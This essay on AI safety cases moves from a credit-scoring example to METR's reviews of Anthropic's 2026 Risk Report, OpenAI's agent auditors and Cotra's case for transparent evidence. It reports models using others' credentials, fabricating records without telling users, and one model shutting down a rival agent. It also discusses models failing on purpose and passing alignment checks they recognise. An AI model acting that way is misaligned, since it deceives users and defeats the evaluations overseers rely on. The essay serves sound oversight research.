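| Smaller claim | What a test can add | What an explanation can add |
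|---|---|---|
| Few approved borrowers default | The default rate among held-out borrowers | Very little |
| This will still be true in 2027 | Results on loans made after the training data ends | A warning that the model relies on something about to change, such as a state benefit that is ending |
| The model wrongly refuses few newcomers | Repayments by newcomers who got loans despite low scores | The model's reliance on credit history, which suggests checking newcomers |
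| Staff will notice if any of this stops being true | How quickly staff detect errors that someone has planted | A faster diagnosis once an alarm goes off |

Explanations mostly help the lender here by suggesting where to look. They can do more for the claim about 2027, because the lender has no data from that year to test on. If the model is readable and gives the benefit no weight, the lender has reason to expect that ending the benefit will not directly change anyone's score, though it could still change who repays.

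*Every Explanation Is a Simplification* argues that the output of an explanation method becomes evidence only when someone documents its limits. Before a lender puts a SHAP chart in its safety case, it should state what the method leaves out, the conditions under which the result is reliable, what would break those conditions, and the evidence that they hold now. For example, if the supplier has updated the model since the chart was made, the chart may describe a model the lender no longer uses.

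A safety case also has to remain true after release. Locherer and colleagues recommend indicators that monitor a specific claim instead of average performance. In their example, an alarm goes off when a machine that detects people misses someone in five successive images. If the machine missed only those five in 10,000 images, its detection rate would be 99.95%, but it would have missed the same person five times in a row. When the alarm goes off, an explanation of what the machine responded to may help engineers find the cause faster.

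Frontier developers are building safety cases from similar kinds of evidence. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a task to try to make a model misbehave. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. An audit that finds nothing will be useful evidence only if OpenAI also publishes how often its auditors detect known faults.

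### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such a case looks like for a frontier model. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

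Another claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four smaller claims support this, none stated more strongly than "unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of these particular models, and an alignment assessment, which looks for signs of misalignment before release.

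If each of the four independently halved the odds of a fault, an initial chance of 10% would fall to 0.7%. But they probably miss some of the same faults, since Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models with earlier versions of the same assessment.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a report in the Japanese trade press, Anthropic raised the rating because of its models' behavior in evaluations. In a test where several AI agents competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

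METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their safety, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

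The difference fits the standard for evidence described above. A model that could carry out a catastrophic plan would probably also succeed at other long and difficult tasks, so a model's failures at those tasks are evidence that it could not carry out such a plan. This inference doesn't hold if the model can fail on purpose, which is why Anthropic needs its claim about hidden abilities. An alignment assessment is harder to rely on, because a misaligned model that recognised the assessment might produce the same clean result as a well-aligned one. In March, METR (2026) had questioned for much the same reason whether Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was sensitive enough.

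Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

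METR had earlier accepted a conclusion while objecting to some of the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the argument rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

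An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on this argument. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive non-public data for that review. If later models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will have to rely on its safeguards and alignment evidence, the parts of its case that Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing.

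### Whether a safety case is the right form yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that structured safety cases are the right priority for frontier AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' arguments and more effort producing and publishing new evidence.

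Engineers who build safety cases might reply that the method is useful because companies have to state their claims precisely. That is a fair defence, and the missing answer in Anthropic's survey shows that checking a company's argument can expose mistakes. But dividing a claim into eight parts does not help if nobody knows how to measure some of them.

Publication also has drawbacks. Competitors can copy what they read, and a published test may end up in the next model's training data, which makes a good result less informative. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra accepts such limits, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to judge for themselves, including whether the evaluators did their job well. Outsiders could not do this for Anthropic's monitoring, because the public report left out the examples that lowered METR's opinion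 of it.
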